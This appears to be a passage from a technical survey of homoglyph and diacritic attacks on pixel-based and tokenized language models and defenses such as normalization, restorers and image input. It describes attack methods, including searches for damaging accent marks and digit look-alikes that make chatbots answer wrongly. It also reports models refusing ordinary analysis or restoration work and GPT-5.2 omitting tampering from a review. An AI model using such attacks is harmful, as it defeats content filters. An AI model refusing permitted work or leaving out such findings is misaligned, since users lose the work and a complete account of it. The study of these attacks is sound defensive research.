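The filter also weakens the main advantage of visual input, which is that text that looks the same produces the same image. The "ö" in "schön" can be encoded as a single character or as an "o" followed by a separate accent mark. The two versions look identical, but the filter turns the one with the separate mark into "schon" and leaves the other unchanged, so the model receives different images. Any step before rendering that depends on the character codes can cause this problem. Gorman and Pinter (2024) similarly warn in *Don't Touch My Diacritics* that models working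 from rendered text still need care with earlier processing.

Unicode normalization removes this inconsistency. The NFC form joins a letter and its mark into a precomposed letter where one exists, and NFD splits them. The table shows what remains after different filters. "All nonspacing marks" is a Unicode category that covers most accents in every script.

| Input | Delete U+0300–036F | NFC, then delete U+0300–036F | NFD, then delete all nonspacing marks |
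|---|---|---|---|
| ö as one character | ö | ö | o |
| o followed by two dots | o | ö | o |
| b followed by a circumflex | b | b | b |
| b followed by a mark from another block | mark stays | mark stays | b |
| ł or ø | no change | no change | no change |

Starting with NFC treats both encodings of ö alike and preserves German spelling, but an attacker can still use any accented letter that has a precomposed form. Starting with NFD prevents this but also erases real umlauts.

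The filter also misses marks outside the main block. *When Vision Fails* lists five blocks containing 256 combining marks in total, and the filter does not cover 144 of them. The attack never used those 144 because Arial Unicode could not draw them. A renderer that can take missing glyphs from other fonts, such as PIXEL's, may well draw them. Arabic vowel signs and the dot that changes some Hindi consonants also fall outside the filter's range. The filter therefore leaves ordinary Arabic and Hindi intact but does not protect against misplaced marks in those languages.

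Some letters pass through all three filters unchanged. Gorman and Pinter point out that Unicode treats the Polish ł and the Scandinavian ø as separate letters, with no accent to split off. A rule based on character names, like Rusert and colleagues' cleaning step, can reduce ł to l, and so can a comparison of glyph images.

In English, broad stripping loses little beyond the accents in names and in words such as "café". In other languages it can erase differences in meaning. Modern Greek uses an accent to distinguish νόμος (law) from νομός (county). In Fon, a language of Benin, tó means "ears", tò means "sea" and tô means "country", an example from *FFR v1.1* (2020), a Fon–French translation project. Fon also puts tone marks on the letter ɔ, which has no precomposed accented forms, so even the gentler NFC filter would delete those marks.

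A system could strip accents and then restore the correct ones, but current methods make too many mistakes. Gorman and Pinter cite word error rates of just over 10% in Hebrew, about the same in Arabic and more than 40% in Vietnamese. They recommend consistent normalization and advise against stripping in most cases. A defender who knows which language to expect could allow only the accented letters in that language's alphabet. For German, this would limit the attacker to ä, ö and ü, but the attacker could still use a search to exploit those, and foreign names would lose their accents.

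Such filters cannot help when the text is on paper, because the character codes are gone and the OCR model has to handle the marks itself. Boucher and colleagues describe a legal team that prints its disclosure documents with stray marks so that the other side can read them but cannot search the scanned copies.

### Training on marked text

Where deletion would do too much harm, the researchers recommend adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked examples paired with the correct output. They did not test this either. Rare placements may still ruin the output of a model trained on randomly placed marks, and an attacker will look for those placements.

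Training on optimized examples would address this more directly, but generating them would take a lot of computing time. In the 2021 translation experiments, the search averaged 432 seconds per sentence. At that speed, generating one attacked version of every sentence in a TED training set of roughly 200,000 would take about 1,000 days of computing. A defender could split the work among many machines or use the model's internal values to find harmful marks faster. But the model changes as it trains, so old examples gradually stop being its worst cases.

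If adversarial training teaches a model to give the same output with and without accent marks, the model may ignore marks that change a word's meaning and translate "schön" ("beautiful") as if it were "schon" ("already"). Boucher and colleagues raise a related risk, that the model will learn to recognize characters too distorted for people to read. An attacker could then submit text containing words that only the model can recognize. Adversarial training therefore needs a limit on how far the examples may depart from normal writing, and only tests with readers can set it. A sensible limit for English would be too loose for Fon or Vietnamese.

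### Later attacks

Some OCR models released since 2023, such as DeepSeek-OCR, use a language model to turn a whole page into text. Language models can often repair a damaged word from its context, which should help against a few stray marks. But Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, found that DeepSeek-OCR depends heavily on context. When they corrupted words and sentences so that the context no longer helped, its performance fell from about 90% to 20%. Conventional OCR systems, which split the job into separate steps, held up much better. A defense built on a model like DeepSeek-OCR might replace unusual names, codes or slang with more likely words, even without an attack.

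Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, attacked DeepSeek-OCR using only the text it returned. Their program makes small random changes to all the pixels of a page at once, estimates which changes push the output away from the original transcription, and adjusts the image accordingly. An attack counted as successful if the similarity between the new and original transcriptions fell to 0.05 or less, where 1 means identical. None of the nine pages completed in the pilot reached that threshold, and attempts to make the model output a chosen text also failed. On some demonstration pages, however, the model repeated itself, stopped early or printed parts of its own instructions.

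This is weak evidence that newer OCR would withstand accent marks. The threshold is met only when almost all of the text is lost, while changing one word may be enough to get past a filter. The pixel changes also had to be faint, and the page went through JPEG compression, which can erase them but not the solid black stroke of an accent mark.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an optimized attack on PIXEL or the pixel models that followed it. Researchers have tested altered spelling on two successors that generate text, *PIXAR* (2024) and *MIXAR* (2026). *MIXAR* acknowledges that vision models' known weakness to adversarial attacks is a concern for pixel-based language models too, but its tests replace a set share of characters with look-alikes without searching for the most damaging replacements. The confusables test of PIXEL did not search for them either.

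Accent marks could be effective against PIXEL because accents are rare in its mostly English pretraining text and a single mark changes a noticeable part of one of its small patches. Its weights are also public, so an attacker could practice the attack on a private copy. Fine-tuning on marked text might remove much of the weakness. To find out, researchers would have to run the search against the complete system, including any filter, and compare the result with that of the same number of marks placed at random.

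## Recovering the letters without a pixel model, 2025–2026

A defender with a good text model may prefer to keep it and turn look-alikes back into ordinary letters before passing text to the model. Rule-based recovery did this well against accents in 2019, but only on look-alikes that the researchers had generated themselves. *BitAbuse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of restoring letters in text from real scams.

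### Look-alikes in real phishing emails

The emails came from bitcoinabuse.com, a site where people reported Bitcoin scams and pasted in the messages. In a typical email, the sender claims to have hacked the recipient's computer and demands bitcoin to keep a video private. Lee and colleagues collected 262,258 emails from May 2017 to January 2022, removed those not in English and split the rest into 325,580 sentences. Of these, 26,591 contained look-alike characters, and they labelled each altered word by hand with its original spelling.

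For comparison, they ran VIPER on the other 298,989 sentences, replacing characters with image-based neighbors at p = 0.2.

| | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Words altered | 58% | 58% |
| Characters altered | 26% | 20% |
| Different substitute characters | 317 | 525 |
| Average uses of each altered spelling | 6.9 | 2.5 |

VIPER altered about a fifth of the characters in nearly every sentence, while the scammers' sentences cluster around three levels of alteration. Sentences with 7–9% of their characters altered usually had accents added to vowels. Those with about a third altered usually had Greek letters, and those with about two thirds altered usually had letters from many scripts, such as an Armenian letter in place of h.

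The accents matter because the same-image argument doesn't apply to them, and scammers were using them years before Boucher and colleagues attacked visual models with them.

### Five ways to restore a word

The simplest method Lee and colleagues tested was SimChar, an automatically compiled lookup table. Their OCR method read each character separately and took the most likely letter. Their spellchecker replaced each word with a dictionary word a few edits away.

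Their main method was Character BERT, a version of BERT that takes single characters as tokens. Given an altered sentence, it predicts the original character at each position, using the characters on both sides. They trained it on pairs of altered and original sentences. They also asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI chat model from 2024, to restore the text without giving it any examples.

The table shows word accuracy, the percentage of positions in a sentence where the restored word matches the original. Character BERT trained on 60% of the sentences in each set.

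| Method | Real | Synthetic | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 55.2 | 33.7 | 35.5 |
| OCR, one character at a time | 65.3 | 31.8 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7 | 50.3 | 52.0 |
| Spellchecker | 89.1 | 71.3 | 72.8 |
| Character BERT | 99.8 | 95.3 | 95.7 |

About 42% of the words in each set were unaltered, so a program that changed nothing should have scored about 42. The lookup table and the OCR method scored lower than that on the synthetic set, so they apparently damaged some unaltered words.

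One scam sentence originally contained "have started tracking your internet activities". OCR turned "have started" into "hqva stqrtad". The spellchecker found no match for the last two words, and GPT-4o mini wrote "taking about internet activities". Character BERT restored the whole sentence.

The OCR result is a poor guide to OCR defenses in general because this model had to identify each character alone, while Boucher and colleagues' OCR models read whole lines and could use neighboring letters. This model had particular trouble with accents.

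GPT-4o mini's score is also too low, because it refused to restore about 13% of the mixed set over its content and because a single missing or extra word puts all the later words in the wrong position. On a measure that ignores word order, it beat the spellchecker by 80 to 71 on the mixed set. Character BERT still led with 93, but it was the only method trained on text from the same source.

All the test sentences contained look-alikes, so the experiment doesn't measure how often Character BERT would damage an ordinary email, for example by "correcting" a foreign name. The cleaning before the tests also removed zero-width characters. Boucher and colleagues had searched for alterations that would make the OCR defense fail, but nobody did the same for Character BERT.

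### Characters the restorer has not seen

Lee and colleagues then trained Character BERT on much smaller shares of the data, so that it met many unfamiliar characters in the test.

| Share used for training | Word accuracy, real | Word accuracy, synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.0 | 53.2 |
| 5% | 99.2 | 70.9 |
| 10% | 99.6 | 87.9 |
| 20% | 99.8 | 92.4 |

Just 1% of the real set, about 266 sentences, was enough for 97% accuracy. Scammers often reuse the same message, and the sentences were split at random between the training and test sets, so both probably contained near-copies of the same sentences. The result shows that a restorer can learn the current scams from very little data, but it's weak evidence about how the restorer would handle a new campaign with different characters.

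The synthetic set is closer to that situation. Lee and colleagues take the 53% as a sign that the model handles unseen attacks fairly well, which seems generous because making no changes should score about 42%. If Character BERT left all the unaltered words intact, it restored only about one altered word in five.

Its errors were more common where several altered characters were adjacent, because each one removes context that would help recover the others. Some errors were obvious nonsense, such as "rktcoin" for "bitcoin", but others were real words, such as "broke" for "brute", which give a later model no sign of a mistake.

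Accuracy also depended on the share of altered characters, though Lee and colleagues plotted this relationship without giving figures. The spellchecker's accuracy fell sharply as the share rose. Character BERT's accuracy held up on the real and mixed sets but not on the synthetic one, and Lee and colleagues conclude that real training examples make the model more robust. But VIPER altered nearly every synthetic sentence to about the same degree, so a model trained only on that set had seen few heavily altered sentences. Synthetic examples with a wider range of alteration rates might have worked as well as real ones. Training on synthetic sentences and testing on real ones would help check this, but the paper reports no such test.

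Character BERT has no useful vector for an unseen character and must infer the character from its neighbors, while a visual model can still use the character's shape. Lee and colleagues suggest combining OCR with Character BERT when training data is scarce, but they didn't build this combination or test a pixel-based model on their data. It's therefore unknown whether a pixel-based model would do better on the characters Character BERT failed to recover.

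Researchers are building similar training data for other languages. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) pairs altered Korean sentences with their originals and includes restoring the originals as one of its tasks.

### Why lookup tables do well in some tests and badly in others

SimChar's poor result is hard to reconcile with Creanga and Dinu's experiment, where a lookup table undid nearly the whole attack. Mapping Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes to Latin letters worked even better for *Baszta* (2026), a safety classifier for Polish. On 520 prompts, a homoglyph attack changed 5.5% of its decisions without this step and none with it.

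The results probably differ because of who chose the characters. The Polish cleaning step reversed substitutions that the researchers had made themselves, as their paper acknowledges, and the classifier had also been trained on the same kind of substitution. The Bitcoin scammers chose their characters without regard to SimChar, and many of those characters were missing from it.

A longer table helps only up to a point. *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt* (paultendo) describes a search for look-alikes missing from the Unicode table. A program drew 12,555 characters, compared each with the 26 lower-case letters and ten digits, and counted a pair as confusable if it scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for similarity. Only 21 of the 793 new pairs scored 0.95 or more, and two thirds scored below 0.8. The list has no natural end, because lowering the threshold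 would add more and more doubtful pairs.

Nearly half of the new pairs are vertical strokes that resemble l, i or j. Adding more entries can't resolve this ambiguity, because a table gives only one answer per character. Lee and colleagues found that scammers used the same character for different letters in different words. If a bare stroke stands for l in one word and i in another, the table must get one of them wrong. A picture of the stroke alone wouldn't identify the letter either. Character BERT can use the rest of the word, and a model like PIXEL can use both the rest of the word and the stroke's shape.

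Letter pairs are another gap, since "rn" can pass for "m". paultendo's *"oy" is ѹ* reports 571,753 cases in which a pair of Latin letters looks like a single character. A table can't simply replace "rn" with "m", because that would turn "barn" into "bam".

Resemblance also depends on the software that draws the text. In 2026, the security company Whisper published a dataset showing whether pairs from the Unicode table are confusable in three common text-drawing systems. Of 2,402 confusable pairs, only 400 were confusable in all three. A table that gives each pair a single label is therefore often wrong for a particular reader, a problem that visual models share.

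Unlike a pixel model, a cleaning tool that uses the table needs a setting for which words to change. The tool paultendo describes in *The new DDoS* by default changes characters only in words that already contain a Latin letter. This protects Russian words such as "Москва" (Moscow), but an attacker can get past it by replacing every letter of a word. A second setting replaces look-alikes everywhere, which suits an English contract but garbles Russian.

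The cleaning tool processes a 10,000-character document in under a millisecond. It recovered every altered term in the developer's tests, though many of the substitutes in those tests came from the same list of 793 pairs that the tool uses.

### Large language models reading the codes

A large language model may need no repair step. In the developer's contract tests, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 understood every altered document. In one contract, the altered words included the "not" in a clause saying that liability "shall not be limited", so losing it would reverse the meaning. Both models got all the altered words right in all five runs. They also understood all 28 uses of "not" in a set of hospital discharge instructions with about half of the lower-case letters replaced.

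Small models do worse. Homoglyphs lowered the accuracy of Altıntaş and colleagues' 14 one-billion-parameter models on simple English questions by 11% on average. The drop ranged from 3% with the Phi-3 and XGLM tokenizers to 28% with Aya's. The test had only a few dozen questions, so a gap of a few points means one or two answers, but 28% is still a large drop for questions such as the capital of France.

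The strong models had other weaknesses. When the developer added blocks of gibberish made of look-alikes before and after a contract, Sonnet 4.6 always refused to analyze it, even if the contract itself was unaltered. GPT-5.2 never mentioned the altered letters while reviewing a contract, although it listed them all when asked to look for tampering. A user relying on its review would get no warning that searching the file for "liability" might find nothing.

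Numbers are harder to recover, because the rest of a sentence rarely determines them. Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, tried to write homework questions that students could read but chatbots would get wrong. Their first attempts failed because ChatGPT and Gemini could still answer a well-known textbook question with nearly every character altered, even when people found it hard to read.

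The researchers then exploited the models' familiarity with the textbook. They picked a number that mattered to the answer, or added one if the question had none. Next they looked for a digit homoglyph that people could read easily but the chatbot couldn't identify when asked directly. They put it into the question and repeated the process until the chatbot answered incorrectly.

In one puzzle, the solver must measure out four gallons of water, starting with a full 8-gallon jug. When the researchers replaced the 8 with a look-alike of 6, Gemini solved the original 8-gallon puzzle. In another question, ChatGPT took a look-alike of 7 for π when it appeared in four places, but assumed it was the 1 from the standard version of the problem when it appeared only once.

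The method eventually worked on all 69 questions, after an average of 1.5 attempts with ChatGPT and 1.7 with Gemini, with about three altered characters per attempt. These figures don't give a failure rate for random homoglyphs, since the researchers chose characters that the models didn't recognize and kept trying until they succeeded. They don't name the model versions. They also don't report how often the chatbots solved the reworded questions with ordinary digits, so some of the wrong answers may not have been caused by homoglyphs. The smallest number of altered characters was zero, which suggests that at least one question was too hard even without homoglyphs.

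The contracts also contained rare characters, including letters from Deseret, a 19th-century American alphabet, and the models still understood the text, so rarity alone doesn't explain the failures. A reader can guess the missing word in "shall ___ be limited to the total fees paid", but nothing else in the jug puzzle shows that the first jug holds six gallons. An attacker would probably do better to alter amounts, dates and account numbers than ordinary words.

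Alexander and colleagues didn't give the models images of the questions. In principle, a model that received an image could use the shape of the 6 or 7. It might still fall back on the familiar textbook version, much as DeepSeek-OCR tends to fall back on likely words.

### The same text as codes and as an image

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of input by testing 12 large models on Chinese social-media posts. Each model labeled posts as hostile, abusive, harmless or too unclear to judge.

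The researchers altered the posts in two ways. The first splits a character into its parts, so that 加 (add) becomes 力口, two ordinary Chinese characters. The second also uses look-alikes from other scripts, so that 加 becomes カロ, two Japanese katakana letters. Two annotators who saw both kinds of altered character without context identified the original 99% of the time.

The table shows the percentage of a model's correct decisions that stayed correct when the researchers altered as much of the post as their list of substitutes allowed. The averages cover the ten models that accept images.

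| Model | Split, as text | Split, as image | Look-alikes, as text | Look-alikes, as image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 76.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.1 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0 | 71.2 | 66.7 | 76.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3 | 55.9 | 62.8 | 72.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.6 | 50.5 | 60.6 | 59.6 |

Replacing 力口 with カロ is a homoglyph swap. It lowered the models' scores by 9.5 points on average when they received text. When they received images, they scored about four points higher on the look-alikes. This roughly fits the same-image argument, but the comparison isn't exact because the two methods don't always split characters the same way.

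Images helped with homoglyphs but not with character splitting, where the models did about six points worse with images than with text. The parts of a split character are common Chinese characters with well-trained vectors, which a text model can use. An image model has to read each part correctly before it can put them together.

On unaltered posts, the ten models were right about 64% of the time with either kind of input, so the images did not obviously reduce accuracy. The labels are disputable, though, and the researchers' annotators often disagreed before settling on the final ones. The detailed comparison also used only 157 posts. Each model got about 100 of them right, and changing one of those correct decisions moves its score by about a point.

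Testing on contracts may have made the large models look more robust than they are. In a test on Chinese posts, GPT-5.5, a newer model than the GPT-5.2 used in the contract tests, lost a third of its correct decisions when it received look-alikes as text. The Chinese test was harder, though, because the posts were short and informal and the substitutions also split characters into pieces.

These results concern general-purpose models that can accept images, not pixel-based language models such as PIXEL. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here compared a pixel-based language model with a learned restorer or a large text model on the same attack, so it is still unknown which protects best.

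For some models, a warning in the prompt may help as much as supplying the text as an image. When Wang and colleagues warned GPT-5.5 that the text might be deliberately disguised, it kept 76.8% of its correct decisions on look-alikes given as text, compared with 76.1% on images without the warning. Across all 12 models, the warning raised the average on text from 66.7% to 70.8%.

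## Rendered words as the input to ordinary language models, 2025–2026

Rust and colleagues had to train PIXEL from scratch, and it can't write text. Another approach keeps an ordinary language model and replaces only its input layer, using vectors computed from images instead of vectors looked up by token number. The model still writes ordinary tokens. Models that also output pixels, such as *MIXAR*, change both the input and the output.

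### One image for each token

Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, built a text-generating model that takes rendered words as input. A text-generating model learns by predicting the next token at every position, so each piece of input needs a definite next token. PIXEL's patches don't provide one, because a single patch can hold the end of one word and the start of the next.

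Yang and colleagues therefore draw each token as a separate image, 50 pixels wide and 20 high. Their program enlarges short tokens and shrinks long ones to fit. A learned matrix turns the 1,000 pixel values into a vector of 768 numbers, which goes into a 12-layer Transformer modeled on Meta's Llama.

Drawing every token each time it occurs would be slow. But the tokenizer has only 32,001 tokens, so the program draws them all once before training and stores the results in a table R, with one row of 1,000 pixel values per token. If W is the learned matrix, the vector for token t is

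eₜ = RₜW

where Rₜ is the token's row in the table. Rendering becomes a lookup. Training changes only W, which has 768,000 values, while an ordinary embedding table for this vocabulary would have about 24.6 million. After training, a developer could multiply R by W once and keep the product. The result would be an ordinary embedding table, except that tokens that look alike would tend to have similar vectors.

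### An altered word that is not in the table

The table has no entry for "bаnk" with a Cyrillic а. Yang and colleagues suggest drawing such strings when they occur or adding them to the table in advance. Either method can supply an image for any string. The harder problem is that the tokenizer uses character codes to determine which strings are drawn.

The next table shows two ways of treating the altered word. The exact pieces in the last column would depend on the tokenizer's vocabulary.

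| | Word kept whole | Word tokenized again |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces | bаnk | b, а, nk |
| Images | one, the same as for "bank" | three, each enlarged to fill its frame |
| Input to the model | the usual vector for "bank" | three vectors for fragments |

The same-image argument fails in the last column. The two words look identical, but their character codes determine where the program cuts the text, so the codes still affect the model's input.

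Yang and colleagues tested attacks only on the assumption that an altered sentence keeps the tokenization of the clean one. They acknowledge that this is usually false and leave the problem open. A defender has only the altered sentence and would need to know the original words to split it in the same places, in which case the defense would be unnecessary.

Splitting the text at spaces would keep altered words whole. But a long word that the model normally receives in three pieces would then arrive as one small, unfamiliar image. Training on whole words from the start would solve that, but the input words would no longer line up with the output tokens, and tokens were rendered separately to keep the two aligned.

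The scaling could also cause trouble, because a substitute wider than the original, such as the full-width ａ, may force the program to shrink the whole word. Every letter then moves, and a single matrix applied to raw pixels is probably as sensitive to such shifts as the pixel vectors of 2019.

### Results on clean and altered text

Yang and colleagues trained the pixel model and a matching text model on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. Training took 100,000 steps, or about five hours on one Nvidia A40 processor. They then measured perplexity, which for n tokens is

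perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln P(tᵢ | earlier tokens))

Lower is better, and a model that guessed evenly among all 32,001 tokens would score 32,001.

In the attack, each character in LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels, had a given probability of being replaced with a random substitute from a list made for the earlier pixel model PIXAR. The substitutions were therefore random noise, not an optimized attack.

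| Probability of replacing a character | Text model | Pixel model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 269 | 139 |
| 0.1 | 18,581 | 185 |
| 0.2 | 46,543 | 242 |
| 0.3 | 63,840 | 311 |
| 0.5 | 79,457 | 485 |

At a probability of 0.5, perplexity rose nearly 300-fold for the text model and 3.5-fold for the pixel model. This comparison greatly favors the pixel model because it received each altered word already correctly segmented, while the text model apparently received whatever fragments the tokenizer produced.

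The two models probably also had different prediction targets. With the clean tokenization, the pixel model's targets were presumably the original tokens. The text model did worse than random guessing at 0.2 and above, which would make sense if it had to predict fragments of altered words that it had rarely seen in training. The test shows that the pixel vectors of altered tokens stay close enough to the originals to be useful, but not how the model would perform on an attacked message.

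SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, allows a fairer comparison because both models give the same kind of answer. Yang and colleagues froze each model and trained a small classifier on its output. As the noise increased, accuracy fell by 0.3 with the pixel model and 0.6 with the text model. These figures may be proportions of the clean score, since an absolute drop of 0.6 would leave even a perfect classifier at 0.4, below the score of about 0.5 expected from guessing. The accuracies themselves appear only in a graph. The pixel model again had the benefit of the clean tokenization.

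A third test used unaltered text in unfamiliar languages. Yang and colleagues took 100 English sentences and their translations from the translation dataset WMT24.

| Language | Text model | Pixel model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 495 | 279 |
| German | 28,857 | 22,387 |
| French | 14,064 | 8,478 |
| Italian | 19,102 | 12,918 |
| Russian | 1,302,480 | 298,420 |
| Chinese | 424,341 | 7,606 |
| Japanese | 503,817 | 5,578 |
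| Hindi | 228,299 | 6,920 |

The pixel model had lower perplexity than the text model in every language. Yang and colleagues still conclude that the text model generalizes better to German, French and Italian, because they divide each model's perplexity by its perplexity in English. This makes the pixel model look worse at generalizing because it is better at English. The results were similar on translations of LAMBADA, where the pixel model's perplexity in Spanish was 7,909 and the text model's was 14,367.

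None of the scores outside English is good enough for practical use. Even the Japanese score of 5,578 is equivalent to choosing among thousands of equally likely tokens. The lead on clean English may also depend on the short training, because every step updates all of W, just as every step updated the whole visual embedder in the 2023 translation models.

### Typed keywords in speech

Rendering single characters as images avoids the tokenizer problem. *PIXEL-KWS* (Arigala, Gundluru and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that listens for a keyword the user has typed. A keyword copied from a web page might contain look-alike characters without the user knowing.

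The program draws each character as a 16×16 image, and a small CNN turns the image into a vector of 64 numbers. Another network combines these vectors into one for the whole keyword. A speech network produces a vector for the recording, and the system reports a match if the two vectors are similar enough. Because the program stores each character's image and encodes a keyword only once, the images add almost no computation at run time.

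The comparison system is identical except that it looks up a learned vector for each character. Both systems learned only from unaltered text. The table gives the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where a system misses true matches as often as it accepts false ones. Guessing would give 50%. In the hard set, the wrong phrases sound similar to the right one. The researchers altered every character for which they had a substitute.

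| Alteration and test set | Lookup, clean | Lookup, altered | Images, clean | Images, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs, hard | 9.55 | 40.85 | 9.57 | 20.81 |
| Homoglyphs, easy | 0.43 | 25.68 | 0.41 | 2.65 |
| Numbers for letters, hard | 9.55 | 36.01 | 9.57 | 31.65 |
| Numbers for letters, easy | 0.43 | 13.13 | 0.41 | 9.31 |

Homoglyphs raised the image system's error rate by 11.2 points on the hard set and 2.2 on the easy set, compared with 31.3 and 25.2 for the lookup system. Using images did not reduce accuracy on clean text. This is one of the cleanest comparisons in the literature because the two systems differ in only one component and have almost the same number of parameters.

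When digits replaced letters, the increases were 22.1 and 8.9 points for the image system and 26.5 and 12.7 points for the lookup system. The digits harmed the image system more than the homoglyphs did, even though they replaced only 42% of all characters and the homoglyphs replaced 67%. Digits had also harmed the 2021 translation models more than homoglyphs had.

Some homoglyphs in this test were not exact copies of the letters they replaced. The vectors for a letter and its look-alike had an average cosine similarity of 0.785, compared with 1 for identical images and an average of about 0 for different Latin letters. The mismatch between a letter and its look-alike probably matters most in the hard set, where the system has to separate phrases that are already similar.

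The lookup system collapsed partly because it had no learned vectors for the substitute characters, much as BERT did in the confusables test. Arigala and colleagues used only ten substitutions, so a developer could also have reversed the homoglyph attack with a ten-entry table. They did not test this fix.

The system draws each character separately and uses a blank image for a space, so that "a bridge" and "abridge" remain different keywords. A zero-width space would presumably also produce a blank image, so inserting one could turn "abridge" into "a bridge". Drawing the whole keyword as one image would avoid this weakness. Arigala and colleagues tested neither invisible characters nor accents.

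### Images for the words a vocabulary handles badly

A hybrid system can keep the tokenizer for ordinary text and use images for the rest. Lotz, Setiawan and colleagues designed one for English-centric language models in *Overcoming Vocabulary Constraints with Pixel-level Fallback* (2025). They aimed to improve translation from other scripts and did not test homoglyphs.

Their program cuts the foreign text into words and draws each word as overlapping pairs of letters, so "Happy" becomes Ha, ap, pp and py. The fallback network, a small Transformer with 92 million parameters, processes each word's pairs and averages the results into one vector. That vector goes into the language model in place of the word's tokens. Lotz and colleagues first trained the fallback network with the language model frozen, then trained both together.

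This model can render whole words as images because it never has to predict the foreign text. Its input images therefore don't have to match its output tokens, as they do in Yang and colleagues' model.

The table gives scores for translation into English on chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words. The expanded vocabulary adds tokens for the foreign language. The byte version uses the same kind of fallback network but feeds it bytes instead of images.

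| Model and source language | Original tokenizer | Expanded vocabulary | Bytes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M, Hindi | 53.2 | 48.3 | 53.2 | 56.8 |
| SmolLM2-360M, Russian | 53.9 | 53.0 | 55.0 | 56.0 |
| SmolLM2-360M, Thai | 36.5 | 34.8 | 46.9 | 48.6 |
| Phi-3-mini, Hindi | 57.3 | 54.7 | 59.5 | 60.9 |
| Phi-3-mini, Russian | 57.9 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| Phi-3-mini, Thai | 51.1 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 53.1 |

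Images scored highest throughout, but they don't account for the whole gain. In Thai, the smaller model improved by 12.1 points with images and by 10.4 with bytes, so most of the improvement came from having an extra network. In Hindi, the same model improved by 3.6 points with images and not at all with bytes.

Shared letter shapes also helped when Lotz and colleagues trained fallback networks on Russian and then for 100 steps on Ukrainian. With the smaller model, the image version scored 44.4, the byte version 39.2 and the original tokenizer 26.8.

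The method slows training by 18% to 76%, depending on the model, but shortens the input. Hindi sentences took up about a fifth as many positions as before. Phi-3-mini, the largest model tested, translated in 26% to 40% of its usual time.

How well this design defends against homoglyphs would depend on how the program decides which words to draw. In one experiment on sentences that mix Hindi and English, it sent text in basic English characters to the tokenizer and everything else to the fallback network. Under that rule, "bank" would go to the tokenizer, but the identical-looking "bаnk", spelled with a Cyrillic "а", would go to the fallback network.

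Their vectors might then have little in common. Lotz and colleagues trained a simple classifier that distinguished fallback vectors of Hindi words from tokenizer vectors of English words without error, though the difference in language may explain part of that result. Mixing the two routes also never gave better translations than sending everything through the fallback network. One attempt to align the vectors cut the distance between the centers of the two groups from 40.7 to 2.6, but translation got worse.

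Sending the whole input through the fallback network would restore the same-image guarantee for exact homoglyphs, but it would give up the tokenizer's vectors for English, which the language model is already trained to use. This could reduce accuracy considerably outside translation. Lotz and colleagues reused a Hindi translation network to sort articles by topic, which helped the two smaller models but cut Phi-3-mini's average accuracy across ten languages from 69.3% to 45.6%.

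### Adding a tokenizer back

DualGPT, a successor to PIXEL, learned from both rendered text and ordinary tokens. Susanto, Wijanarko and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Rendering Bypass Tokenization?*, used it to test whether rendering text as images frees such a model from the weaknesses of its tokenizer. They trained it to transliterate images of text in four Indonesian scripts (Javanese, Balinese, Sundanese and Lampung) into Latin letters.

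One version used the tokenizer of Llama 2, which is designed mainly for English, and the other used a custom tokenizer whose units correspond to the written signs of the local script. The custom tokenizer improved results by 30.2 chrF++ points in Javanese, 20.5 in Balinese, 17.4 in Sundanese and 1.8 in Lampung, which had only 945 training examples. Llama 2's tokenizer had looked better by the usual measures, because it could represent every word and produced shorter sequences.

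Susanto and colleagues conclude that adding a text tokenizer brings back the problem that rendering was meant to remove. Their task suits the custom tokenizer particularly well because it rewards copying the script sign by sign. Each result comes from a single run, and they had no purely pixel-based model for comparison.

The finding applies only indirectly to homoglyphs, which the researchers did not test. At test time their model received an image and the tokenizer affected what it wrote, so an attacker who altered the input would not change the output vocabulary. Yang and colleagues' model is more exposed because its tokenizer also splits the input.

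### Vision-language models that receive rendered text

A vision-language model accepts both images and text. An image encoder turns parts of an image into vectors, called visual tokens, which a language model processes the same way as text tokens. Anyone can give such a model text as an image without building anything new. Researchers have mostly studied this as a way to use fewer tokens.

In *See the Text*, Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025) adapted Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a small open model, to take all its instructions as images. Their renderer draws the text in a 7-pixel font. Each visual token covers four patches of 14 by 14 pixels, enough for between four and five English text tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with supporting passages, the images needed 4.43 times fewer tokens than the text. Computation fell by 70.5%, and response time fell from 5.0 to 3.3 seconds.

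An attack can widen that difference. In paultendo's contract test, homoglyphs raised the number of text tokens more than fivefold. The number of visual tokens depends on the image's size, which most homoglyphs barely change.

The accuracy results are less favorable than the headline average. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, SST-5 is a test of sorting film reviews into five grades, and the average includes two other question sets. The smaller training set leaves out long examples, which would not fit in memory as text.

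| Input | Extra training | TriviaQA | MMLU | SST-5 | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | none | 41.9 | 61.9 | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Images | none | 37.6 | 32.3 | 25.2 | 27.3 |
| Images | 658,000 examples | 43.5 | 52.5 | 44.4 | 37.8 |
| Text | 145,000 examples | 42.1 | 62.2 | 30.0 | 37.8 |
| Images | 145,000 examples | 42.2 | 49.0 | 32.8 | 34.1 |

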